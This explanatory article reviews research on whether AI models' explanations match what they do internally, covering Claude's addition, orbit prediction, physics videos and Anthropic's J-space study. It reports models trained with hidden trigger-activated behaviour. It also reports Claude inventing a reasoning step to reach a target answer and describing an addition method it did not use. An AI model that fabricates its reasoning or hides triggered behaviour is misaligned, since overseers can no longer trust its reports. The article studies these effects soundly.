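Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation was wrong because the model learned to explain addition and to do it in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which presumably describe the school method, but it learned to add because training adjusted its connections until its predictions were good. Nothing in that process makes its explanation match the method it uses. The ball players who believe their eyes never leave the ball make a similar mistake.

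### How far to trust the tracing

Each unit of a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so we learn little by looking at units one by one. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of Claude. It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to identify the ones used for addition. They then worked backwards from the answer 95 to see which features had contributed to it.

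This produces a diagram of the imitation, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Claude answered 91. The two routes therefore seem real and largely separate, though the diagram doesn't predict everything that happens when one fails.

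The imitation also leaves gaps that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues write that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their published successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. There is good evidence that Claude used a rough size and a last digit, but weaker evidence that it did nothing resembling a carry. The researchers did check that the same features were active in the conversation where Claude claimed to have carried the 1, so it hadn't switched to the school method for that question.

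Other research provides some support. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have worked together to replicate and extend this kind of tracing.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Claude could at least state a correct method of addition. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a network that outputs only the positions of planets, so it can't state anything. They wanted to know whether it had learned the law behind those positions.

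In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits, so it matters which of the two a network has learned.

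A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at its inductive bias, which is what a learner tends to conclude from a few examples when many conclusions would fit. They also used the method on simpler problems, such as a walker on a line of five squares who can step left, step right or stay put. If she starts on the first square, "right, right, left" and "right" both take her to the second. They trained networks to predict her next move and then tested whether the networks kept track of the square:

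1. Assign 0 or 1 to each square at random, and label some sequences of moves according to the square where they end.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those labelled sequences.
3. Record the labels it gives to new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels and a fresh copy each time.

A network that keeps track of the square should always give "right, right, left" and "right" the same label. It should often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. The researchers measured both:

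respecting the state = P(same label, given the same square)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label, given different squares)

On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, although every move it predicted was legal.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels were numbers calculated from the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

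The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. After seeing about 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

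F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

which doesn't include the distance at all. When a simple predictor received the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time, so the search itself could find the law.

### What the orbit study leaves open

The result shows that the network's predictions of force didn't follow Newton's law after fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the network contains these five formulas, because a search will fit some formula to almost any set of numbers, and different sets of poor predictions will tend to give different formulas.

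The network also didn't need forces to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. A network that had learned about ellipses and the timing of motion along them could predict the positions, much as a fielder can reach a ball by watching an angle without using the strength of gravity.

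The test may also have required something the network couldn't learn. In these simulations, a planet's mass has no effect on its path, but the force on the planet depends on its mass. The researchers partly addressed this objection by giving the network two examples of the force from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose paths contain some information about both masses, but the recovered formula was still wrong.

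The probe may miss some of what a network has learned. On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on millions of games scored no better than an untrained one at respecting the state, and worse at distinguishing states. Yet it learned to judge which player had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for the untrained one, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board. However, Vafa and colleagues report that, across several kinds of network, higher probe scores went with better performance on such tasks.

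When one of the networks was fine-tuned to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board matched those on the real one. This suggests that it had recovered enough of the board to do the task it was originally trained on.

Other networks can learn Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law from a network trained on orbits, though they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why an ordinary transformer failed to learn about forces, a question the 2025 study left unanswered.

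Newton's law appears many times in the text that language models are trained on, so Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may not have recognized that the law applied. Some errors may also have come from having to write out 450 values, since models make mistakes in long procedures.

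### Right answers and failed subtests

A model may also answer a question correctly without the information that the answer should rest on. In *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) showed six models videos of, for example, a cone rolling towards a wall, and asked whether the cone would reach a mat on the other side. They also gave the models five subtests. Three tested whether a model had identified the moving object, the goal and anything that affected the motion, such as a hole in the wall. The other two tested whether it could predict the motion and judge spatial relationships.

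| Model | Right when it passed both physics subtests | Right when it failed at least one | Share of its right answers for which it passed all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| o1 | 60.1% | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 58.0% | 49.2% | 7.9% |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.4% | 36.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0% | 51.7% | 9.3% |
| InternVL-4B | 47.8% | 48.9% | 6.4% |

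GPT-4o passed all five subtests for only about a fifth of the videos it got right. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often succeed by using shortcuts, without really understanding the scene.

Guessing explains much of this equally well. The main question has two possible answers, and most of the models were right about half the time. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a model that knew the answer for 10 per cent of the videos and guessed the rest would be right 55 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. More than four-fifths of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which are just as likely when a model fails the subtests as when it passes them. The study is weak evidence about skill without understanding, because these models had little skill at the task. o1 and VideoLLaVA-7B did clearly better when they passed the physics subtests, which suggests that for them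 skill and understanding go together.

A failed subtest also doesn't prove that the model lacked the information. The subtests are questions too, and a model might use something about a scene that it can't report when asked.

### Models that describe their own tendencies

Models sometimes describe their own behaviour correctly without having been taught the description. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions, without including any descriptions of it. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws stated that its code was insecure.

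Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave unusually only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes report that they had this hidden behaviour, even when the trigger was absent, but they couldn't normally identify the trigger.

These results don't conflict with the addition study, because Claude was describing a method and Betley's models were describing a tendency. A person may know that she drives too fast without knowing how she judges a bend. The models also may not have been observing themselves, since training on risky choices could have made them answer all sorts of questions as a risk-taker would, including questions about themselves. Their self-descriptions would still be true, and useful to someone trying to find out what a model had learned.

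### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines which parts of a model's internal activity it can report. They measured how a small change in the network's state at one layer affects its final state, from which it chooses its words, and averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts:

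J = average of ∂(final state)/∂(state at this layer)

Applying J to a state gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers average over many texts to separate a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one sentence. J-space is their name for the part of the network's activity that corresponds to a few such words. At most about 25 words are strongly active at a time, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

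In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was active in the J-space just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped it for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. When they swapped the part inside, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

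When the model reasons, it also uses the concepts it can report. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although nobody had written the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Some skills work without the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

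A similar test used text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke new lines in about the right place, with no numbers active in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line break. So a model can report a quantity correctly without using that report to perform the skill, and it can still perform the skill when the report is false.

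Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked its J-space, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. This fits the idea that models can report the content of deliberate reasoning better than the workings of routine skills. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in its J-space in that order. In ACT-R, people can likewise report the results they retrieve but not the rules that retrieve them. But the researchers haven't shown that the lookup for 6 and 9 lies outside the J-space, and the addition study used an older model.

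The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a model may be able to report things that the method misses. The researchers also define the J-space by its effect on words, which guarantees some of its link with reporting. The results on reasoning and routine skills are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved in conversations where no one interrupted it. When they removed the new ethical concepts from its J-space, most of the improvement disappeared. In this case, what the model was ready to say about its conduct helped guide that conduct.

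### When to rely on a model's explanation

Whether a false explanation matters depends on what someone wants it for. Anyone can use the school method Claude describes to check that 36 + 59 is 95, even though Claude reached the answer another way. But the explanation will mislead someone who wants to predict when Claude will get a sum wrong. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer that is 10 too low, and only in sums that need a carry. A system that relies on a rough estimate could be off by 10 in either direction, even on 31 + 42, which needs no carry. Claude's mistakes over many sums would be better evidence of its method than its own account.

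Reasoning that a model writes before its answer deserves somewhat more trust, because the model can use it to reach the answer. But the model can also make up steps. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it. One way to check a written step is to change it and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.
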